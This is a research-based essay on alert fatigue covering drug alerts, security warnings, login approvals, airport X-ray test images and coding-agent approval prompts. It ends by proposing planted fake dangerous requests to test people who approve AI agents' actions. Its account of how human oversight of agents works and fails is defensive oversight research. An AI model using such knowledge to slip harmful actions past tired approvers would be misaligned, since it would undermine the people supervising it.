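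A 30 percent drop in the acceptance rate would be large enough to make some reminders counterproductive. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per appointment and accepts 20 percent of them, which is close to the typical figures in the study. That makes 0.6 accepted reminders per appointment. If a fourth reminder cuts the acceptance rate to 14 percent, the clinician accepts slightly fewer in total, 0.56 per appointment.

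This assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance, which the study can't establish because it compared different clinicians, not the same clinician on days with more and fewer reminders. Causation could also run the other way. A declined vaccination reminder will probably come back at the next appointment, so clinicians who decline more may receive more reminders and more repeats. And clinicians who received more drug alerts per appointment accepted more reminders, which a simple overload theory would not predict.

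Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9 percent of its repeats for the same patient, so repeating the alert almost never changed their decision. An earlier study, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, similarly found that clinicians were far less likely to accept a drug interaction alert if the patient had already received the drug.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitization, but they could follow only six newly introduced reminders over time. Responses to one of these, for flu vaccination, fell after an early peak, probably because patients who came in later had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

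Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find that 178 physicians responded less often over 36 weeks to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7 percent in each time period but was still between 30 and 40 percent at the end. Ancker and colleagues describe this as a fall of 2.7 percent a week, from about 50 to 35 percent, but 36 weekly falls of that size would have brought the rate below 20 percent. The periods were therefore probably longer than a week, and the decline was slow.

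Physicians' referrals to a clinical trial fell faster than their responses to the electronic alert requesting them, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. Physicians may have kept answering out of habit after they stopped considering the request, as train drivers do with a vigilance button. They may also have run out of suitable patients. Because the alert was meant to help research rather than warn of a danger to the patient, responses to drug warnings could decline at a different rate.

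These explanations call for different fixes. If the total amount of work were the problem, clinicians would need more time or fewer patients, and the alerts could stay as they are. If the problem is the number of alerts in an appointment, the hospital should remove the least useful ones, even if each is new to the clinician. If the problem is repeated alerts, the software can save the clinician's answer for that patient until something relevant changes, such as the dose or a test result, although a careless first answer would then last longer. Only desensitization gives much reason to redesign an alert or give clinicians a break from it. If a clinician has already answered an alert for that patient, a redesign would just make it harder to ignore an alert they are right to ignore.

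### An alert that was hard to override

Hospitals can also make alerts difficult to override. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomized trial that they and colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals and published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both makes bleeding much more likely.

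The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly junior doctors, to two groups. In the first group, the computer blocked any order for one of the drugs if the patient was already on the other. To get round the block, the clinician had to phone the pharmacist or state that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was normal practice.

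The researchers had defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57 percent of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 percent of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered an alert. The block's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

But four patients in the first group didn't get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive measure. Two others got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The researchers found no sign that the delays had injured anyone, but the university's ethics board ended the trial about a month early. The board had originally questioned whether denying the control group the alert was ethical.

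Only 52 patients in the first group were involved in an alert, so about one in 13 of them had a delay. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits of avoiding the combination outweighed these harms, because nobody had examined how many patients were injured by taking both drugs. The trial therefore leaves open whether the block did more harm than good. It does show that the desired response was a flawed measure of success, since a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed would also count as responding correctly.

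Blocking is a safe default only when the action can safely wait. Stopping a train is usually safe, but delaying a sick patient's treatment often isn't, and AI agents will face both kinds of case. Waiting to delete old files does almost no harm, while waiting to install an urgent security fix could be worse than installing it without permission. A block also needs a quick override for all legitimate exceptions. In Philadelphia, the message included instructions for getting the antibiotic in an urgent case, but its instruction to clinicians ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic, with no mention of patients who needed both. Someone should also check on blocked orders within hours to prevent a three-day delay.

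### Severity levels

Many systems reserve blocks for the most dangerous orders and use weaker alerts for the rest. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives results from a hospital with three levels:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
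| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42 percent of the alerts but only about 1 percent of the interceptions. The hospital could have avoided many interruptions by dropping the reminders or showing them somewhere that didn't require a response, but it would first need to know whether any of those 517 interceptions prevented something serious. The high share at the mandatory level doesn't show that people pay more attention to severe warnings, because alerts designed to stop prescriptions will stop most of them whether or not the prescriber has thought about the warning.

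Severity levels help only if they match the actual danger. In one study in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 89 percent of high-severity interaction alerts, 96 percent of medium and 85 percent of low. Either they weren't using the levels or they disagreed with how they had been assigned.

### Removing and filtering alerts

The best evidence for removing alerts comes from intensive care. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024), ran a randomized trial in which units switched at different times to a system that gave interaction alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Across nine units, staff gave patients 12 percent fewer high-risk combinations after the change, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. This is stronger evidence than a lower override rate, which a hospital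 can achieve by deleting the alerts that people ignore. The improvement is modest, though, and doesn't show whether fewer patients came to harm.

Agreeing on which alerts to remove can be difficult. Van der Sijs and colleagues later asked doctors and pharmacists whether their hospital could safely turn off 24 alerts that doctors often overrode, and found only limited opportunities to do so. An interaction that is harmless for most patients can be dangerous for a few. Intensive care units may be able to turn off more alerts than other wards because their staff already monitor patients closely.

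Machine learning could in principle remove an alert for one patient and keep it for another. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, found ten studies of this approach in hospitals. In the studies that measured the number of alerts, it fell by 14 to 90 percent. Only two of the ten systems were in use with real patients, and nobody had tested any of them on data from a different hospital.

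One of the two was MedAware, a commercial system that looks for unusual prescriptions, at a hospital in Israel. The hospital's older software raised alerts for 37.1 percent of prescriptions, and MedAware for 0.4 percent. Doctors changed their prescribing after 5.3 percent of the older software's alerts and 43 percent of MedAware's. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes this as more than eight times as many prescribing changes, but that is true only per alert. Per 1,000 prescriptions, the older software led to about 20 changes and MedAware to fewer than two. Many of the 20 may have been trivial, and MedAware also found problems that arose after the doctor had prescribed the drug. The hospital ran both systems together. A hospital that replaced the older software with MedAware would have far fewer interruptions but might also lose some useful corrections.

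Other filters hide alerts that they predict the prescriber would override. Graafsma and colleagues reviewed a study of 3.5 million alerts in which the best model could hide 54 percent of them while keeping at least 99 percent of those that users would have acted on. This would save a lot of time, but the model learns from prescribers who may not be paying attention to the alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become automatic after many false alerts. If doctors habitually dismiss a dangerous alert, a filter trained on their responses will learn to hide it, and they will lose the chance to notice the mistake. For allergy alerts, a safer signal is a record that the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction, because it doesn't depend on the doctor's habits.

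## Computer security warnings and login approvals

A doctor who overrides a prescribing alert usually knows the patient, but a computer user warned about a download often has much less to go on, and the warning may contain the only sign that something is wrong. Security warnings are also easier to study than drug alerts, because researchers can show people a fake danger without hurting anyone. They have done so to measure how quickly people stop paying attention to warnings and to compare ways of keeping their attention.

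### A week in a brain scanner

For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people at the same time each day for five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the warnings were. Forty warnings appeared four times a day each. Twenty always looked the same, and the other 20 had a different change each time, which could be an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The remaining images showed ordinary software. Some of these were new each day, which helped the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

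The scans showed repetition suppression. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a neural response that weakens when a stimulus is repeated. Activity in visual-processing areas on both sides of the brain fell over the four viewings in a day. Eye tracking showed the same pattern, with the average number of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) falling from 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

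A night without warnings restored about half of the attention participants had lost during the day. They lost about 0.25 fixations with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 over a day's four viewings, and regained about 0.37 by the next morning's first viewing. Mackworth's clock-watchers, by contrast, recovered fully after half an hour's rest. The brain scans also showed recovery on most days, but no significant recovery on the fifth. Recovery may weaken with time, but the sample was small, and a direct test showed weakening in the eye movements but not in the scans.

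Attention to the changing warnings faded about a third more slowly within a day and a fifth more slowly across days, but it recovered no better overnight. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), an earlier paper by the same group, had also found less habituation to changing warnings. It scanned 25 people and tracked the mouse movements of another 80 on their own computers.

### Three weeks with an app store

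Less attention doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, since people may recognize a familiar warning at a glance and still respond correctly. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment with 102 students, who had to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones for 15 weekdays. The apps came from a store the researchers had secretly built.

Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. About a third of the warnings included one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting the owner's photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The researchers had told the students not to install apps with these permissions, tested that they knew the four permissions, and warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many of these apps.

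At the start, students refused 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76 percent. Refusals declined even though students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. In the study's statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of a refusal by about 2.7 percent with the fixed design and 1.2 percent with the changing one. Students were also more likely to refuse after a day or more without warnings, though this result was only just significant, and only on a one-sided test.

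Another possible explanation, besides habituation, is that students read the warnings but concluded that they were empty threats, since nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues point out that neither group faced consequences, yet students with changing warnings refused more often than the others. This is good reason to think that fading attention explains much of the 21-point gap between the groups. But the comparison doesn't explain why refusals also fell by 11 points among students with changing warnings. Some of them may have learned that the warnings didn't matter, in which case a new color scheme wouldn't change their minds.

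Changing the design also has practical drawbacks. The researchers created 16 versions and switched to a different set of four every four days, but a real product would need new ones for years. A warning with no fixed appearance might also be easier for a criminal to imitate.

Redesigning security warnings may not be enough if other messages on the screen look like them. *The Fog of Warnings*, which draws on two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment, reports that people who habituate to ordinary notifications can also habituate to security warnings, even if they know the difference. Making the warnings look or work differently from the notifications reduced this effect. A user who has dismissed hundreds of unimportant messages could therefore ignore an important warning that resembles them, even the first time it appears.

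### Making people handle the key information

A new design draws attention to the whole dialog, but often only one line matters. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several ways of directing people to that line. One displayed it in yellow on black. The others kept the risky button disabled until the person had waited or done something. In one, a highlight spread from the button to the line during a five-second delay. In another, the letters of the line appeared gradually. The "swipe" version required people to move the mouse pointer across the line, and the "type" version required them to retype it, with pasting disabled.

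To test these under heavy repetition, the researchers asked 872 people to click "yes" on as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first the key line showed only the number of dialogs answered so far. Halfway through, for most groups, it changed to an instruction to click "no" to finish early. The researchers measured how many people clicked "no" the first time they saw the instruction.

| Version | Dialogs answered before the change (median) | Noticed at once | Seconds on first dialog (median) | Seconds on last dialog before the change (median) |
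|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54 | 14% | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Yellow on black | 50 | 15% | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Highlight and delay | 15 | 59% | 14.8 | 7.5 |
| Highlight and gradual reveal | 15 | 56% | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| Highlight and swipe | 18 | 44% | 29.7 | 4.5 |
| Swipe | 17 | 58% | 37.0 | 5.1 |
| Type | 6 | 74% | 57.9 | 15.9 |

About 61 percent of people with the plain dialog never clicked "no" at all, compared with 6 percent of those who had to type.

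The comparison isn't quite fair, because people answered the plain dialog much faster and so saw it many more times. The researchers partly corrected for this by showing another group the plain dialog only 22 times before the change. Just 13 percent of that group noticed the change, so the extra repetitions don't explain the advantage of swiping. They could still explain some of the advantage of typing, since the participants who typed had typically seen only six dialogs.

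A follow-up by the same group, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), addressed this by varying the number of repetitions. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) reports that the change came after 1, 3 or 20 dialogs, or after 150 seconds. With no special design, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third as repetition increased. It also fell with some of the designs meant to hold attention, but not with the two that made people interact with the key line itself. So a delay may work well at first, but people can learn to look elsewhere while they wait.

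Typing is slow, though. At the speeds in the table, someone who answers 100 dialogs a day would spend about 26 minutes on them if they had to type, 9 minutes if they had to swipe, and under 2 minutes with the plain version. Busse and colleagues report that people in the follow-up got faster at swiping with practice but not at typing, and that its researchers therefore recommended swiping. Typing makes more sense for an action that is rare and hard to undo.

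These were artificial tasks in which the dialogs were the whole job and a mistake had almost no consequences. People who found swiping or typing tedious also had more reason to look for a way to finish early. To address the lack of consequences, Busse and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment in a study of 1,236 people, then ran a version in which each correct click earned a small bonus and a wrong one wiped out everything earned so far. (Everyone was eventually paid the maximum.) Having money at stake made people significantly more likely to follow the instructions, and a larger bonus had a greater effect. Losing the bonus also made people a little more careful afterwards, at least for a short time. Repetition and the design of the dialog still mattered when money was at stake.

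### Reading a warning and ignoring it

Noticing the key line helps only if people then respond to it sensibly. In another experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to review online games. One game led to what looked like a Windows dialog for installing software. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. Each person saw the dialog once.

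With the plain dialog, 63 percent of people installed the software from the genuine publisher and 61 percent installed it from the suspicious one, so the misspelling made almost no difference. When people had to retype the publisher's name, the figures were 60 and 32 percent. Yellow on black was nearly as effective, at 65 and 39 percent, although it did not help in the repetition experiment. An experiment that shows each person a warning only once can therefore make a purely visual change look much more effective than it is.

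Yet 31 of the 96 people who had to type the suspicious name to install the software did so. Afterwards, 23 of the 31 correctly picked the misspelled name from a list, so they had probably read it and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who noticed such an error often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. The other eight couldn't identify the name they had just typed, which suggests that people can copy a word without considering what it means.

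Forced interaction can also deter people from harmless actions. In a smaller experiment, a game requested permission to store a website cookie. With the plain dialog, 47 of 82 people granted it, but only 7 of 30 did when they had to type. A dialog so tedious that people abandon it will also reduce dangerous approvals, so designers should check what happens to safe requests too.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

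The evidence from everyday browsing is more encouraging. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in two browsers, using data from people who had agreed to share it. They calculated how often users continued past each kind of warning:

| Reason for the warning | Mozilla Firefox | Google Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a fake site that tries to steal information) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
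| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In earlier laboratory studies, 55 to 80 percent of people continued past similar Firefox identity warnings. In one study, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they either felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Such studies may therefore overstate how often people ignore warnings.

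The pattern makes sense given how often each type of warning is accurate. Almost all the malware and phishing warnings concerned real dangers. Identity warnings can mean someone is intercepting the connection, but they also appear when a website's owner has set it up badly. Earlier research had found that one in five of the thousand most popular sites with encrypted connections triggered a false warning. Users mostly heeded the reliable warnings and were more willing to continue past the unreliable ones, much as students in the alarm experiments matched their responses to the share of true alarms. But the warnings also differed in wording and appearance, so reliability probably isn't the whole explanation.

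The gap between the browsers on identity warnings is harder to interpret. Part of it arises because Firefox, by default, saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. A user who left one suspicious site and visited another nine times despite the warning would see two warnings in Firefox and continue past one, a rate of 50 percent. In Chrome, a user who made the same decisions would see ten warnings and continue past nine, a rate of 90 percent. Chrome also gave users no way to continue to certain important sites when the check failed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap, because users would probably have been cautious on those sites.

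Extra clicks apparently explain little of the difference between browsers. Chrome users continued past identity warnings more often than Firefox users, and doing so took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. But Chrome users also continued past malware and phishing warnings more often, even though that took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. About 85 percent of Firefox users who reached the last step of an identity warning completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, after which another click won't change their minds. This is consistent with the dialog experiments, because an extra click adds work without making people look at the information that might change their decision.

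Users also showed signs of fatigue. Chrome users continued past the most common identity warning, for a certificate from an unknown issuer, more often than any other: 82 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for expired certificates. They also continued past it faster. This could be habituation, but the common warning may also have been a false alarm more often. However, Firefox users unticked the option to trust the site permanently 21 percent of the times they opened the final dialog, so at least some of them were paying attention.

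Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Among Firefox users, 35 percent of those on Linux continued past phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent on Windows. Users of Chrome's least tested version, which is meant for advanced users, continued past 55 percent of malware warnings. Akhawe and Felt didn't measure skill directly, and the pattern didn't hold for every warning. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that software developers will be especially careful with an AI agent's approval prompts.

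The data don't show whether users understood the warnings they heeded. Some may have left only because the page looked alarming. That reaction is good enough when almost every warning is true, but when many are false, it also keeps people away from safe sites.

### Login approvals and number matching

Many online accounts now require a second step after the password. The service sends a request to the owner's phone, and in the simplest version the owner taps "approve". Anyone who has stolen the password can also trigger that request, and attackers have sent one request after another until the owner approved one. Some owners presumably tapped out of habit, since nearly every request before the attack had come from their own logins. Others may have assumed there was a technical fault, or just wanted the phone to stop buzzing.

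Number matching makes it harder to approve a login by reflex. The login screen displays a short number, often two digits, which the account owner has to type into their phone. This takes a few seconds if the owner is the one logging in. If an attacker is logging in somewhere else, the owner can't see the number because it is on the attacker's screen. An owner who typed two digits at random would have a 1 in 100 chance of approving the attacker's login each time, or about 10 percent over ten requests. Asking the owner to choose from three numbers on the phone is much weaker protection, because a blind guess would succeed one time in three.

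This protection against blind approvals comes from the design and doesn't depend on the owner staying alert. The dialog experiments didn't test how many break-ins it prevents. Their "type" version is the closest comparison. It held up well under repetition, but those participants could always see the text they had to copy. A company could measure the effect by sending harmless, unexpected login requests to randomly chosen users of each version of the login prompt and counting the approvals. A fall in break-ins after a company introduced number matching would be weaker evidence, since attackers change their methods and companies often tighten several defenses at once.

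A correct number shows that the person with the phone has been in contact with the login session, directly or through someone else, but not that they should have approved the login. An attacker can phone the owner, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number. A fake website can pass the owner's password to the real one and display the number that comes back. In both cases the owner enters the correct number, as the system requires, and lets the attacker in.

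The number also looks the same whether the login is safe or not, whereas retyping "Miicr0s0ft" at least puts the warning sign in front of the user. The phone can show the login's location and the app's name, but the owner can copy the number without reading either.

Number matching would help even less with an AI agent's approval prompts, because the user normally did start the session and has to judge what the agent proposes to do. Having the user type the name of the folder the agent is about to delete would be more useful.

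## Airport X-ray screening and planted test images

Typing a folder's name makes a user read it, but after hundreds of harmless requests, they still have to recognize that deleting this folder would be a mistake. Airport screeners have the same difficulty with X-ray images of bags. They judge every bag, often within a few seconds, and almost none contains a bomb or a gun. Many airports therefore insert fake threats into the images to keep screeners attentive and to find out who misses them.

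### Why people miss rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when targets are rare. The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search images somewhat like the ones airport screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* reports that these participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

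The leading explanation, which Cox (2026) summarizes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one and give up searching sooner. Psychologists call the first change a shift in criterion. This shift makes sense for someone who only wants to minimize mistakes. If half of all bags contain a target, that person should report one whenever a bag with a target is more likely to produce the image than a bag without one. If only one bag in a hundred contains a target, a bag with a target should be at least 99 times as likely to produce the image. But missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag. If it were 99 times as bad, the screener should use the same rule as when half of all bags contain a target.

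People could also be missing targets because they get into a fast rhythm of answering "no". An experiment tested this by putting a target in 98 percent of the images (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2010, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*). False alarms rose, as they would if people had shifted their criterion toward answering "yes", but people did not speed up their very frequent "yes" answers.

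Fleck and Mitroff nevertheless argued that many misses are slips of the finger. They asked 20 people to look for tools among toys, birds, clothes and fruit, and gave half of them a key for reversing their previous answer. The share of targets missed was:

| | Target in 50% of images | Target in 10% | Target in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction key, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
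| Correction key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

People used the key almost entirely to correct misses, so they had evidently noticed many of these targets a moment too late. But each person saw only 20 targets in the 2 percent condition, and groups of ten people are too small to rule out a remaining effect.

Other evidence suggests that slips are only part of the problem. Fleck and Mitroff themselves discuss an experiment in which penalties for answering too fast slowed people down, but they still missed many targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for two letters, each of which appeared in a tenth of the images. The students missed about 32 percent of the targets, and they had never looked at more than half of those they missed. A correction key can't help with a target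 that the searcher never saw. Similarly, letting users take back an approval would help those who clicked too fast, provided the agent hadn't already acted, but not those who never noticed the danger.

### Trained screeners

Training doesn't remove the effect. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study of newly trained airport screeners. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. The screeners were better at detecting them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last.

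Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, gave 71 professional screeners two one-hour tests. Threats appeared in one of every eight images in one test and in half the images in the other. When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms. Buser had told them how common threats would be, yet the difference in false alarms grew over the first 20 minutes or so, as they experienced how often threats appeared. This suggests that a warning such as "dangerous requests are rare but serious" would have little effect on someone who has just approved 200 safe ones.

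How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people find it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A person who often sees an agent try to delete files might still miss its first attempt to send a password to a stranger.

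Adding people does not reliably solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect among people who label data for AI systems. Combining their judgments usually reduced misses, but not in one condition where individuals already missed more than half of the targets. In that case, majority voting increases misses. If three people each independently miss a target 60 percent of the time, the majority misses it about 65 percent of the time. Letting any one of them raise the alarm would cut this to about 22 percent, but would also cause more false alarms.

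### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection mixes fake threats into a screener's normal work. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe a typical system at a European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The software picks an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat from a library of about 1,000 and blends it into the image of a real passenger's bag. It did this to 2.9 percent of the bags. The screeners knew about the tests but not when one would come.

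A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the real bag again without the fake image. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. Hofer and Schwaninger add in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message appears if the screener doesn't spot a fake threat within a set time.

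The system records each hit or miss under the screener's login. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalize them for their results.

### What the scores measure

One test is a poor measure of a screener's performance, because some fake threats are much easier to spot than others. Buser and colleagues analyzed nearly 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners over four years. They wanted a reliability of at least 0.7, where 70 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance. This took 93 tests per screener in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because the average hit rate had risen and most screeners had similarly high scores. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. In the last half-year that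 would have taken 324 tests per screener, and 82 percent of the screeners had seen fewer.

Screeners' scores on the fake threats predict how well they find real objects. The airport also ran covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags, and screeners caught 79 percent of nearly 1,200 attempts. A screener whose hit rate on the fake threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent better odds of catching a smuggled item, equivalent to catching roughly 85 percent instead of 79 percent. However, screeners found a higher share of the fake threats than of the smuggled items, so the scores are better for comparing screeners or time periods than for estimating how many real bombs would get through.

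Planted tests can also show whether a rule about working conditions is justified. European screeners may inspect images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, a limit that probably comes from research on the vigilance decrement. In a four-month trial at one airport, Buser let a group of screeners continue for up to an hour. Their hit rate on fake threats fell over the course of a session only when they were working through images quickly. An employer could use the same method to find out how many approval prompts someone can handle in an hour.

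### Whether planted threats improve detection

Becker and colleagues provide good evidence that planted targets can improve detection in a laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L. One image in ten contained a T. Students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 more images and, after each answer, showed them where the T was or told them there wasn't one. For about half the students, the extra images were scattered among the others and all contained a T. The rest saw them in a single block, and only half contained a T. The benefit was about the same for both groups.

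But the benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os. This may be because of where they looked first. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but didn't inspect more of each image. They also got better at finding that letter without feedback, so the improvement was probably mainly because targets seemed more common. Feedback still appeared to help, perhaps because without it people didn't notice the planted targets they had missed.

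Planted images made up a sixth of the images in the first experiment and a quarter in the others, while airports plant them in only 1 to 4 percent of bags. An airport might therefore get a much smaller boost. Becker and colleagues mention research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with airports that hadn't, but the adopters may have differed in other ways. Performance data from the American system are classified, which makes the question hard to settle.

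Most other remedies have done worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with planted targets was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image. The case for using planted tests to measure attention is stronger than the case for using them to improve it.

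### Recognizable fakes and misleading scores

A screener can pass a test by recognizing that the image is fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 test images, and the screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through solid objects or lay at odd angles, and others were where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but 8 percent of those projected into bags.

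This seems to distort the scores only slightly. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a follow-up with 83 other screeners, found that badly aligned threats were easier to detect, but estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Familiarity with the images may matter more, since Buser and colleagues could not tell whether hit rates rose over the four years because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before.

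Nearly all the bombs screeners see are planted images, so they may come to see their job as finding the tests. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that an image contained no fake threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, so that a threat may still be physically in the bag.

The hit rate also ignores false alarms, so screeners can raise their scores by flagging more bags. Some systems insert a complete image of a bag, with or without a threat, which lets the airport count false alarms. But inserting whole bags works only where the screener can't see the real bag.

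### Planted requests for people who supervise agents

Companies could test people who approve AI agents' actions in the same way, by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous request. The evidence for this proposal comes mainly from baggage screening and laboratory searches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in agents' output, and researchers planted a dangerous command in a 2026 study of testers. There seems to be no published example of a company doing this routinely.

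The fake requests would have to be realistic. A request to delete a folder that exists in the user's project, made when the agent might plausibly tidy up, would be a fair test. A command unrelated to the task would be as unrealistic as a test image of a gun lying on a purse. The requests would also have to cover several kinds of danger, including leaked data and unwanted payments, because practice with one kind may not help with another. Some should be unusual but safe, so that a user can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

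Nothing should happen if the user approves a fake request. It is probably safest for the software that displays the prompts to create the fake request without involving the agent, so that clicking "allow" sends no command. The agent's real request should then appear for a separate decision, just as a screener examines the real bag again. Otherwise the user might think they had already dealt with the real request.

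Feedback should immediately point out the detail that made the request dangerous. If a user refuses a dangerous request that was not a test, the software should make equally clear that it was real, and somebody should investigate why the agent made the request.

The right rate of fake requests is harder to choose. Suppose that 5 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous and the company adds 20 fake ones. The user then sees a request that looks dangerous about once in 41 prompts instead of once in 200, but four out of five of these are fake. Each fake request is another interruption, though unlike most prompts, it has a consequence if the user isn't paying attention. Nobody has measured whether that consequence makes up for the extra interruptions.

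A low rate of fake prompts limits what a company can learn about one person. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day, one of them fake, would need about five months to complete 100 tests. Fifty such people would together complete 100 tests in two days, and if they caught 80 of the fakes, their true hit rate would probably be between 72 and 88 percent. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a large drop in the group's attention after a change to the prompts, but it gives no basis for disciplining any individual.

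## Approval prompts in coding agents

Much of the evidence on approval prompts for AI agents comes from coding agents, which write software by reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Dangerous requests are rare, as dangerous items are in airport screening, and users see dozens of similar prompts a day, as they do with security dialogs. In 2026 researchers began to measure how well users handle these prompts. During the same year Anthropic replaced most of the prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

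### From a proposed command to a click

In a coding agent, a language model proposes commands, and a program called a harness runs them and returns the results. Before a riskier action, the harness can pause and ask the user for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file outside the project folder. The agent wrote a one-line script to check whether the file existed, replace the word with a standard tool called sed, and search the file to confirm the change. Codex displayed the script and asked the user whether to run it.

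A user can typically allow the command once, allow it always, or refuse. Allowing it once runs only that script. Allowing it always creates a standing rule, and here Codex offered to stop prompting for "sed -i", the command that edits a file in place. The user was thinking of one word in one file, but such a rule could also cover later edits to much more important files.

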